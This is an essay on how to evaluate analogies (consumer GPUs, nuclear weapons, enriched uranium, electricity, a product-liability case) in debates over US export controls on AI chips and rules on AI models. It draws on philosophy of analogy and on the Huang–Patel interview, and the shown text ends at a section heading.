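# Comparing AI to Phones, Electricity, the Internet and Encryption: How to Judge Analogies in Arguments over Controlling AI Chips and Models

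## AI chips, models and the argument from analogy

Governments have several ways to influence who builds and uses advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United States has relied mainly on limiting sales of the specialised chips that AI needs. People disagree about whether such limits are wise, and both sides tend to argue by analogy. Some compare AI chips to game consoles, and others compare them to nuclear material. Some predict that rules on AI models will meet the same end as the old rules on encryption software, and some call AI the new electricity.

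Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, called the comparison stupid when speaking to a class at Stanford University. He said that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) and that he recommends them to his own family, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody", as Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reported.

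Huang also opposes export controls on AI chips, so a listener could easily take the remark as a reason against them. But it is a reason only if the controlled chips share whatever makes the chips a billion people own harmless at home. They would also have to stay harmless when a foreign company or ministry owns many thousands of them, rather than a household owning one. Huang could be right that a GPU is not a bomb without having given any reason against requiring a licence. Nvidia's own position allows for this. On November 30, 2026, the company expressed confidence in Congress to set limits on which chips may go to "countries of concern", and in what quantities.

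### What governments can control, and how

Nvidia first sold GPUs to draw video game graphics, which requires many small calculations that can run at the same time. Training an AI model also requires many such calculations. Computers adjust billions of numbers until the model gives good answers. The chips in AI data centres work on the same principle as gaming GPUs, but they have more and faster memory and exchange data at high speed, so thousands of them can work on one model. Specialists call these chips, and the data centres that house them, AI compute.

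Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and customs officers can stop them at a border, but smugglers can also hide them. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang conceded that computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, though he denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

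A developer can use a chip without owning it. A company in China can rent computing time in a data centre in Malaysia and send its work there over the internet. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, mentioning reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A government that wants to limit AI compute therefore has to consider data centres abroad as well as chip shipments.

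Model weights are a different sort of thing. They are the numbers that training has settled on, and they sit in a file. Whoever has the file and enough chips can run the model, and copying the file costs next to nothing. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model, and they cannot call the copies back afterwards. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell hosted access: the customer sends a request over the internet and gets back an answer. Hosted access leaves the developer able to refuse a customer, watch for misuse or close an account. (It is easy to confuse with renting chips. A customer who rents chips can run any model on them, while a customer with hosted access can use only the model on offer.)

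These differences matter for every comparison with an older technology. Encryption software is a file, as are model weights, so its history may be relevant to weights but have little relevance to chips.

The oldest tool is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or know-how can go to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licensing for AI chips. Whether a seller needs a licence can depend on the chip, the destination or what the buyer will do with it. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 uses all three criteria, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including China, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia,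 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips might be sent on from there. It also covers advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries.

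Location verification checks that a chip is roughly where its exporter had permission to send it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some such check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that possible methods include site inspections, company attestations and "ping" signals from the chip. Timing a ping can limit how far away the chip could be. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within ten milliseconds is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. The Commerce Department would choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections would satisfy it, and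 an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

Remote disabling goes further than verification, which lets the authorities learn that a chip is not where it should be but leaves it running. A kill switch would let someone stop the chip from a distance.

The remaining tools apply to models and the companies that make them. A government could limit release, for instance by forbidding a developer to publish weights or by delaying hosted access until the model passes certain tests. It could also license developers, as it licenses banks, so that a company would legally need permission to train a model above a certain size.

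As of early December 2026, the United States requires export licences for advanced chips and, since November, for chips in data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. The law does not yet require location verification. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), congressional leaders have agreed to put the Chip Security Act, which would require it, into the annual defence bill, but Congress has not yet passed it. For now, Nvidia is making foreign firms that rent out AI computing use its own tracking software. No federal statute requires a kill switch, a permit to release a model or a developer's licence, although in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models for a few weeks.

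### The form of the argument

An argument from analogy reasons from a source case, which is the familiar thing, to a target case, which here means AI chips or models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a form that comes to this:

1. The source case resembles the target case in certain known respects.
2. The source case has some further feature.
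3. So the target case probably has that feature too, or one like it.

An argument from analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion, and how strongly the premises support the conclusion varies widely. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the equations for the two problems have the same form. At the other extreme, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have living creatures because they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid claimed only that the idea was "not unreasonable". Most comparisons in the argument over AI are closer to Reid's than to the engineers', though the people who make them usually claim more than he did. An analogy may show only that an idea deserves a closer look, and a legislator deciding whether to pass a law needs more than that.

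In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table with a column for each case and corresponding items side by side. The rows show similarities and differences between the cases, and the columns show how the items within each case are related, especially what causes what. In a table of Reid's argument, Earth's moon and Mars's moons appear in the same row as a similarity. Whether having a moon helps a planet support life is a question about how the items in Earth's column are related, and adding more similarities between the planets will not settle it.

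Below is what Huang's remark would have to contain to count against export controls, though he did not lay it out this way. The arrows mark what the argument infers about the target case.

| | Source case: graphics chips at home | Target case: AI chips under export control |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | They run many calculations side by side | They run many calculations side by side |
| Similarity | They have ordinary civilian uses | They have ordinary civilian uses |
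| Difference | Households own one or a few each | Data-centre operators buy thousands |
| Further feature | The owner can do little harm to another country with them | ⇒ A foreign buyer can do little harm with them |
| What follows for policy | Governments have no security reason to restrict them | ⇒ Governments have no security reason to restrict them |

The inference depends on why the graphics chip at home is harmless. The cause that produces the outcome in the source case is called the mechanism, and the table doesn't specify it. The chip may be harmless because it is just a device for doing arithmetic, in which case the number of chips makes no difference and the inference holds. Or it may be harmless because one chip is far too little to train an advanced model, in which case the left-hand column doesn't show that a buyer with ten thousand chips is harmless. Tom's Hardware adds that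 AI chips are dual-use, meaning that they have both military and civilian uses, so armed forces could run intelligence analysis or autonomous systems on the same hardware that a business uses.

Opponents can also reject the left-hand column altogether. Scott told the hearing that the race with China was not simply about "the next iteration of consumer products". Amodei's comparison puts nuclear weapons in that column, and Huang replied by pointing to a difference between bombs and chips. Any two things have many known similarities and differences. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote on probability, called the similarities the "positive analogy" and the differences the "negative analogy".

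### Failure, harm and illegitimacy

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI, including nuclear weapons and "the new electricity." People who oppose a control on AI chips or models use such analogies to argue that it would fail, do harm, or be illegitimate, meaning that the government would have no right to impose it even if it worked.

Huang's figure of a billion owners could support any of these claims. One person might argue that controls would fail because no government can keep track of a product owned by a billion people. Another might argue that controls would do harm because a billion people would lose something useful. A third might argue that nobody should need the state's permission to buy an ordinary household good, and Huang's mention of his family comes closest to this claim. Each claim connects the same number to its conclusion in a different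 way, so different evidence would confirm or refute each connection.

Evidence of smuggling, for instance, shows that the chip controls fail to stop some chips, but they may still have an effect, since smuggled chips may be fewer and more expensive than legal ones. The evidence has no bearing on whether the government was entitled to impose the controls. Whether controls seem workable also depends on how people picture the technology. *AI is Like…* points out that regulating a digital technology can seem more or less feasible depending on whether people stress its physical side, as with submarine cables, or its apparent immateriality. Someone who thinks of AI as racks of chips will probably find control more practical than someone who thinks of it as a file.

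Whether a control does harm is a separate question from whether it works. Huang believes that the United States gains when the world's developers build on American chips and would lose that advantage by shutting a country out. If he is right, a control could keep every advanced chip out of China, as intended, and still do the damage he fears. Similarly, Amodei's comparison, if it holds, shows that selling the chips is dangerous, but a ban on selling them might still fail.

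With illegitimacy, the link down the column is a reason, not a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a well-known legal example of this type of argument. In 1932 the British House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen such harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later applied the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But when a defective crane injured a workman, the court refused to apply it, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift resembles a crane far more than it resembles a bottle of ginger beer, but this did not help the workman, because the reason for the manufacturer's duty was missing.

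The same goes for someone who argues that licensing AI models would be as wrong as licensing books. They have to say why licensing books is wrong, and then show that the same reason applies to AI models. It would not help them to point out that banned books have usually found readers anyway, because that concerns whether bans work rather than whether they are wrong.

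## How to test whether an analogy holds

The easiest way to judge an analogy is to count the similarities and differences between the two cases. Logic textbooks commonly include the rule that more similarities make an analogy stronger and more differences make it weaker. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill reasoned that if two things we know well agree in nine properties out of ten, the probability that they agree in some further property is 0.9. In general, *n* similarities and *d* differences give a probability of *n*/(*n* + *d*).

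The rule of counting similarities against differences fails in practice. Jensen Huang's comparison of AI chips with the graphics chips people have at home rests on two similarities (parallel calculation and civilian uses), against one difference (how many each owner has), which gives a score of two thirds. If someone split "civilian uses" into games, film editing and medical imaging, there would be four similarities and the score would rise to four fifths, although the chips had not changed. The person counting usually has a side, too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that advocates of an analogy pick out similarities and critics pick out differences, so neither list is a fair sample. There is also no limit to the similarities someone could list. Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, ask whether an apple is like a pear because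 it is a fruit or like a tennis ball because it is round. They conclude that two things can be similar only in some stated respect.

Even an exact count would include similarities that have no bearing on the conclusion. In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein compared swans with line segments. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" among segments. Every swan matches itself in colour. If one swan matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. The same is true of segments and length. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared logical properties give no support to the idea that segments of the same length do too, because swans gather as a result of how birds live, not the logic of "same colour as". The counting rule would wrongly treat these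 similarities as at least a little support.

A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is today, which made it less like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

Textbook authors add that the similarities must be relevant. They also advise readers to trust an analogy less when they know little about the two cases, and more when its conclusion is modest. These last two pieces of advice can conflict. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Thomas Reid's argument for life on other planets suggestive because its conclusion was so modest, but Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

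### What makes a similarity relevant

Mary Hesse, whose table separates similarities from causes, thought that the known features of the source case must be causally linked to the feature that the argument carries over. The analogy fails if an essential part of that link is shown to be missing from the target case. For example, physicists once treated heat as a fluid that flows from hot places to cold ones. The theory of fluid flow depends on the total quantity of fluid staying the same. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work, so its quantity does not stay the same. Hesse considered the comparison unacceptable for that reason.

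Her demand for a cause is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles electricity made in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and the crack it makes. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory kind, so Franklin suggested that it might attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that connected the twelve features with attraction to pointed metal, but they occurred together regularly enough to make an experiment worthwhile. Mathematicians also reason by analogy, even in geometry, where there are no causes.

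Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, keeps Hesse's idea but allows links other than causes, such as a proof or a strong statistical correlation. His articulation model requires the arguer to state clearly how the known features of the source case connect with the feature that the argument projects onto the target. There must also be no good reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. Differences that play no part in the connection do not matter, however many there are.

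The philosopher of science John Norton doubts that any general conditions can sort good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he gives the example of fish and whales. Fish live underwater and have gills, and the two traits are causally connected. Whales also live underwater, but they have no gills. Discovering this requires knowing something about whales, because the form of the argument doesn't reveal it.

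Norton argues that a good analogy depends on a particular fact that is true of both cases. In 1610 Galileo reported that, through his telescope, he had seen bright points appear in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, then grow and join it. Mountain peaks on earth catch the morning sun in the same way while the plains are still dark, and Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains. The argument works because sunlight travels in straight lines and so forms shadows in the same way in both places. With that fact and some geometry, Galileo could calculate that the highest peaks rose about four miles. He could have compared the moon just as well to a face turning towards a lantern, since the tip of the nose lights up first.

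Norton finds the same attitude among engineers. They use the friction of a fluid in a pipe to estimate how fast the fluid will lose heat, because friction is easier to measure. They tested this analogy by taking measurements rather than by weighing similarities against differences, and found that it fails for liquids and gives a rough estimate for gases in turbulent flow.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that this describes Galileo well, since Galileo already knew how shadows work. Often, though, people don't know the shared fact at the start, and they use the analogy to look for it. For example, among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are *x* and *y*, then *x* + *y* is some constant *c*, and the area is *x*(*c* − *x*), which is largest when *x* = *c*/2. One might guess that among boxes with the same total length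 of edge, the cube has the largest volume. The proof for rectangles uses a formula for area, a formula for perimeter and a rule from calculus for finding a maximum. Each of these has a counterpart for boxes, so the guess is a good one. A mathematician can see this without knowing the general theorem that covers both shapes, and may find it by following up the guess.

Bartha's own test is therefore undemanding. The arguer lists the features that the connection in the source case depends on. At least one of these features must have a known counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack a counterpart. If the argument meets both conditions, its conclusion is "worthy of investigation".

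People who argue about AI policy are nearly always in the position Bartha describes, because nobody has established a law of when export controls fail that would let them deduce what will happen to chip controls. But Bartha's conditions are too weak to justify a policy, since an argument can meet them when one feature matches and the arguer knows nothing about the others. A government that acts on a bad guess may do lasting damage, whereas a physicist who follows one up loses some time. So before the government decides, someone has to meet Norton's demand and find out the facts about the target case.

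### The snail, the lift and the crane

Donoghue v Stevenson and the rulings that followed it show how important it is to base an analogy on the right feature. On August 26, 1928, a friend bought May Donoghue a ginger beer in a café in Paisley, Scotland. It came in a dark glass bottle with a metal cap. Donoghue had drunk some of it when her friend poured out the rest and, by her account, a decomposed snail floated out. She said she suffered shock and gastro-enteritis, and she claimed £500 from the maker, David Stevenson. She had no contract with him, and none with the café either, because her friend had paid. Stevenson's lawyers argued that without a contract a maker owed the consumer no duty, unless the product was dangerous in itself or the maker knew it had become dangerous.

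In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords decided three to two for Donoghue. The manufacturer's duty depended on there being "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination", a phrase Lord Atkin used to mean a check by anyone, including the consumer, between the factory and the harm.

The Lords assumed that Donoghue's story was true and decided only whether it would give her a claim, though people often retell the case as one in which a court made a manufacturer pay damages over a snail. There was never a trial and no witness gave evidence, according to a handout from the Insurance Institute of London, and Stevenson's executors settled after his death. The case is therefore good authority on what manufacturers owe their customers, but not evidence that snails got into ginger beer.

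It was unclear which feature of the case should count in later ones. A Scottish court had already rejected a claim over a mouse in a bottle of ginger beer, and the only difference Lord Buckmaster could find between the two cases was "that a mouse is not a snail", which nobody thought mattered. The table compares the ginger beer case with two earlier cases that Atkin discussed, and with the lift and crane cases, where courts had to decide whether his principle applied.

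| Product | Chance to inspect it before the accident | Did the firm owe a duty of care? |
|---|---|---|
| Ginger beer in a dark bottle (1932) | None | Yes |
| Rope slings for unloading cargo (1929) | None for the porters who used them | Yes |
| Badly repaired lift (1941) | None for the passenger | Yes |
| Coal wagon with a defective brake (1897) | A second railway company had taken it over and could inspect it | No |
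| Defective crane (1932) | The workman could inspect it, and knew of the defects | No |

The slings and the wagon were both used to move cargo, and both injured workmen, yet the courts treated them differently. Whether there was a chance to inspect explains all five results.

But a pattern can have more than one explanation. The legal digest *Negligence* (2018) lists the crane case under breaking the chain of causation. That suggests another reason for the result: the workman carried on although he knew of the defects, so the accident was no longer the firm's doing. The two explanations lead to different results for a workman who could have examined the crane but never did. He would lose if a chance to inspect is enough to defeat his claim, but he might win if only actual knowledge counts.

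The dissenting judges in Donoghue's case thought inspection was irrelevant. Lord Tomlin said that a sealed container could make carelessness easier to prove but had no bearing on whether the maker owed a duty. Lord Buckmaster could see no way to stop the duty from spreading to every product, and even to houses. "If one step, why not fifty?" he asked. A manufacturer's lawyer made a similar argument in 1935 before the Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia. The lawyer asked whether a foundry that cast a faulty rudder would have to pay for everything if the rudder broke years later and a liner was wrecked. *Negligence* records Lord Wright's reply that too much would have happened between the casting and the wreck. He could set that limit because he knew the reason for the duty, which depends on a direct connection between the maker's carelessness and the injury, and he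 could not have found the limit by listing resemblances between rudders and ginger beer.

### Six tests

The six tests below draw on Hesse, Bartha and Norton and on the product cases, but none of the three philosophers sets them out in this form.

1. *Which control, on which thing, is the conclusion about?* A licence to export a chip is a different control from a switch that disables it at a distance, and neither one takes back a model that people have already downloaded. Someone who predicts only that "AI controls" will fail has not yet said anything that evidence could confirm or refute.

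2. *Is the history of the source case accurate?* Well-known cases shrink into slogans as people repeat them. Sometimes a correction makes no difference to the argument, as with the unproved snail. Sometimes the outcome that the argument relies on never happened.

3. *What mechanism produced the outcome there?* This is Hesse's and Bartha's demand for a link within the source case. For a claim of illegitimacy, the link is a reason. If two explanations fit, as they do for the crane, the arguer has to choose between them or show that the conclusion follows from both.

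4. *Is that mechanism at work in the target case?* Here the arguer needs evidence, and it is not enough that nobody has shown the mechanism to be absent. The evidence will usually be about chips, models, buyers and prices. More reading about the source case will not supply it.

5. *Is there a blocking difference?* A blocking difference is one that stops the mechanism from working in the target case. The workmen whom the coal wagon injured may have had no better chance to inspect it than Donoghue had to inspect her bottle. But the second railway company did have that chance, and this was enough to relieve the first company of a duty. A critic who points to a difference has to explain how it interferes. That AI is newer than ginger beer, or more complicated, is not yet an objection.

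6. *Does an equally good comparison point the other way?* Walliser and colleagues imagine someone calling Bruges the Venice of the north because of its canals. Someone else replies that the title belongs to Antwerp, which was a great commercial city as Venice was. Each is right in the respect they have in mind. In an argument over policy, the rival comparison has to pass the first five tests as well, and being vivid is not enough. If both comparisons pass, two mechanisms may be pulling in opposite directions, and the dispute is then about which is stronger.

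Suppose a lawyer argues that companies selling hosted access to an AI model should answer for harmful medical advice, just as Stevenson had to answer for his ginger beer. The lawyer's reason is that customers can't look inside the model, just as Donoghue couldn't look inside the bottle. This is an argument for a duty to pay damages, which would fall on the developer of a hosted model. It has no bearing on whether anyone should need a licence to release one. The case also limits what the lawyer can claim. The Lords recognised a duty to take reasonable care, so Donoghue would still have had to prove that Stevenson was careless.

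The duty existed because the maker could foresee the injury and the consumer could not examine the product. Part of this clearly holds for the model, since a customer with hosted access never sees the weights and would learn little from billions of numbers. But customers see the answer before they act on it, and some can check it, so the reason applies better to a patient asking about an unfamiliar drug than to a pharmacist asking the same question. There may also be a blocking difference, because a hospital that tries out the model for months before offering it to patients is in the position of the second railway company.

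The rival comparison, with the crane, is weaker than it looks, even if the developer warns that the model makes mistakes. The workman knew what was wrong with the crane, but a customer who relies on the model despite a general warning doesn't know which answer is wrong. The lawyer's comparison therefore still holds, but for fewer people than the lawyer had in mind. It applies only to those who use the model directly, for questions whose answers they cannot check.

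### What a passed test is worth

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing new compounds on mice when one of them, meperidine, made the animals' tails curl into an S. Only morphine was known to do that. He guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The curled tails were a good reason to run those tests, but would not have justified giving the drug to patients without them.

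An analogy that passes all six tests gives a similar kind of support. Its conclusion deserves serious attention, and opponents can no longer dismiss it as a figure of speech. How far anyone should act on it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A government might reasonably start collecting data on where chips go if an analogy made smuggling seem likely, but it would want further evidence before banning a whole class of sales.

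An analogy can occasionally prove its conclusion. Suppose the amount a buyer will pay for a used car depends only on its age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If two cars match in all six, the buyer must value them equally, so the value of one tells us the value of the other. This works only because the list is complete, and nobody has a complete list of what makes an export control succeed or fail.

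An analogy that fails a test no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Even if the history of encryption had no bearing on chips, chip controls might still fail, for instance because smugglers could bring in as many chips as buyers wanted.

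## AI chips as mass-market products or as nuclear material

Jensen Huang's remark at Stanford was brief, but he made the case behind it at length in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed in Patel's *Jensen Huang*. Patel said at the outset that he didn't know what he thought about selling AI chips to China and liked to play devil's advocate, then questioned Huang about it for more than half an hour.

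Huang told Patel that Nvidia's chips do far more than run AI. They also speed up molecular and fluid simulations, particle physics calculations and data processing, and a drug company can build its own supercomputer out of them. Most of the chips that do run AI also seem to be outside the laboratories people worry about. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI and its four best-funded rivals together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

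Huang also thought that refusing to sell would achieve little, because a GPU is "a chip that they can make themselves." He said China has plenty of electricity and can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company held back its release. Huang said that Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing, and that China already has that much. He wanted the United States to handle the danger by staying ahead and by getting American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for. He thought telling people that AI is like a nuclear bomb would only make them hate and fear it.

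He did not ask for unlimited sales. American laboratories would get the newest chips first, and he said nobody was proposing to ship everything to China at all times. The first of the six tests is to identify the argument's conclusion. His is therefore that the United States should not give up the Chinese market, which leaves room for some licensing.

### One card and a hundred thousand

A commenter on the Tom's Hardware report of the Stanford talk suggested that one GPU is "like 0.001% of an atomic bomb factory". By that estimate, 100,000 GPUs would equal one factory. The commenter was probably joking, but companies train advanced models on clusters of about that size.

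Epoch AI estimates the sizes of the two data centres in "H100 equivalents", each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists a speed of about 210 trillion operations a second for the RTX 5090, Nvidia's most powerful card for home use, in a number format common in AI training. An H100 performs about 990 trillion. The largest training run that Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Dividing that total by a machine's speed gives the time the machine would need for the same run.

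| | H100 equivalents | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's, at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 0.2 | About 76,000 years |
| Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, China (January 2026) | 130,000 | About 45 days |
| Meta's Prometheus site, United States (May 2026) | 760,000 | About 8 days |

No real training run reaches peak speed, so all three times are too short, and the home card has too little memory for the job. Pooling the cards in many homes wouldn't help much, because chips must exchange data constantly during training and home internet connections are slow. The difference in electricity is just as large. In November 2026 the biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, enough to run 1.8 million RTX 5090s and more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

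The table suggests that a graphics chip at home is harmless because it can do too little arithmetic, rather than because arithmetic is all it does. A data centre also does only arithmetic, but it does enough to produce a model that no household could. Huang's figure of a billion owners therefore fails the fourth test, because the limit that makes the chips harmless in people's homes is gone when one buyer has 100,000 of them.

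The contrast is weaker for running a model than for training one. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 could run open-weight models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, since developers of small models often tune them to do well on particular tests. Even so, someone with one card can use abilities that recently needed a data centre, as long as somebody else has trained the model and published the weights. That person still can't run many copies. Patel thought this limit mattered a great deal, because a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

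The table also gives Huang some support. Alibaba already has a site that could repeat the Grok 4 training run in a few months, so if a run of that size were enough to build a dangerous model, keeping more chips from China would come too late.

The comparison with consumer goods still holds in one respect, which is that most people and companies that use these chips do nothing that concerns another government. A control that interfered with all of them would do a lot of damage for little gain. This is a good reason to aim controls at large purchases and exempt the graphics card in a gaming computer, but it is not a reason to have no controls.

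### Memory chips and electricity

Huang's best reply came when Patel said that compute, while not a nuclear weapon, "enables a weapon of a kind". Huang answered that Patel might as well say the same of electricity, microprocessors or DRAM, a computer's working memory. He was applying Patel's reasoning to other things to show that it led to an absurd conclusion. This works against the argument as Patel stated it, because a model that breaks into computers needs electricity as much as it needs chips, and nobody wants to require export licences for electricity for that reason.

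Patel can repair the argument by adding that the buyer must be short of the item and the seller must be able to withhold it. Electricity meets neither condition. No American company could cut off China's supply, and Huang himself said that China has so much electricity that it is practically free. Chips meet both conditions if Chinese developers are short of them, and Patel said that the founders of Chinese AI companies had complained of a shortage.

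Memory chips are a bad example for Huang because, as Patel pointed out, the United States already restricts the technology for making the most advanced DRAM. Huang replied that American companies sell a lot of memory and processors to China, and that he thought this was right. Both descriptions were correct, since American policy allows sales of ordinary memory but restricts the means of making the best. It is therefore not absurd to treat memory this way.

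Huang also claims that China can make AI chips itself. The nuclear comparison helps his opponents answer this claim. North Korea makes its own nuclear weapons and first tested one in 2006, yet nobody takes this as a reason to sell it more of them. A sale still adds to a buyer's supply when the buyer can make some of what it wants, though it adds less than it otherwise would.

In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, Smith (2026) asks why developers pay Nvidia so much for new chips if they could do as well by wiring together cheap older ones. When Patel raised a similar question, Huang said that Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's chips because they are better and easier to program, but would use Chinese chips if they had no choice. This is consistent, but it means that a sale leaves the buyer better off than it would have been. Huang accepted this: "And of course we're going to send them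 compute. So what?" He was no longer denying the risk, but arguing that the United States would gain more than it lost because developers everywhere would keep building for American chips.

### Nuclear weapons

In Davos on January 20, 2026, Dario Amodei said that selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China would be "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The Trump administration was then moving to let Nvidia make such sales. The H200 is a data-centre chip, and it was no longer Nvidia's best. Amodei repeated the comparison six days later in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay also warns that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not have the maturity to use it, as quoted in Fortune (2026).

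Amodei's comparison between selling H200s and selling North Korea a nuclear weapon has a definite conclusion, since it concerns the sale of a particular chip to a particular country. But nobody has sold North Korea a nuclear weapon, so there is no outcome to learn from. Amodei relied on his listeners to agree that such a sale would be mad. They would agree because the buyer is hostile, the weapon has no peaceful use, and the buyer could kill a great many people with it the next day. A buyer of H200s could use them to design medicines, and to do harm would first have to train or obtain a model, find a harmful use for it, and succeed in carrying that out.

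Amodei doesn't seem to think that chips are like bombs in this respect. In an earlier essay, quoted by 404 Media, he wrote that the goal was not to deny China the "immense benefits" of powerful AI in science and medicine. He feared that if China had equally good AI, it could put more talent and money into military uses and take the lead. His argument is about the balance of power between two large states, so North Korea is an odd comparison.

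The rest of his comparison is better. *Anthropic's CEO stuns Davos with Nvidia criticism* reports that he imagined the seller of the weapons boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He was mocking the idea that a sale is good for the United States because the product is American. His criticism applies to any dangerous product, however much or little harm it does. Patel made the same point when he asked what good it would do if a Chinese company found the flaws in American software first, but on Nvidia's hardware. Huang agreed that this would not be good and said the United States should not let it happen, but he did not explain how selling the hardware would help prevent it.

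### Enriched uranium

Patel compared AI to enriched uranium, arguing that both have good and bad uses but "we still don't want to send enriched uranium to other countries." Huang called this a lousy analogy.

The uranium comparison, as Patel stated it, fails the second test because countries do sell each other enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations run on fuel with 3 to 5%, while bomb makers want about 90%. Companies sell power-station fuel abroad under government licence, and international inspectors check that the buyer does not divert it. This history supports licences and inspections for chips, with stricter rules for the most dangerous grades, but not a general refusal to sell. It also casts doubt on Huang's alternative of talking to China, at least as a substitute for controls, because governments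 have both negotiated over nuclear material and restricted its sale. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* calls Huang's faith in dialogue naive and recalls that a truce on hacking between Presidents Obama and Xi lasted perhaps three months.

Enriched uranium is the hardest part of a uranium bomb to get, and a state can't build one without it. Compute may be similar. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that argues for tighter chip controls, says that compute is the most important ingredient of advanced AI and that talent, data and clever methods count for little without enough of it. Huang thinks the methods matter more. He said that better computer science can make the same hardware ten times as productive, and that China's real advantage is its large number of AI researchers.

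His point about methods suggests a difference between uranium and chips that could keep the mechanism from working for chips. Physics sets the enrichment a weapon needs, which has not changed since 1945, and no quantity of uranium enriched to 5% will explode like a bomb. Nobody knows of a similar threshold for chips, and the number needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. The home graphics card that runs last year's best models is an example. Withholding uranium can keep a country from having a bomb for decades, while withholding chips can delay a particular ability and perhaps limit how widely a country uses it.

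Although Patel brought up uranium, it was Huang who argued as though compute were like it. Huang said China had already passed the threshold for the abilities that worried Patel, so more chips would make little difference. Patel denied that there was any threshold. He said any additional compute helps because the buyer can train a better model and run more copies of it. He wanted American companies to have a model like Mythos first, so that they could repair their software before anyone attacked it, but he didn't claim that controls would keep China from ever having one.

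A delay is enough for that purpose, so Patel's argument still holds without the threshold. It requires only that the rival has trouble making the ingredient and that the harm is bad enough to justify the losses from withholding it. Those losses are much greater for chips than for uranium, which has few uses outside reactors and weapons. The harm must therefore be correspondingly serious, and the comparison with uranium can't show whether it is.

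### How much harm the models can do

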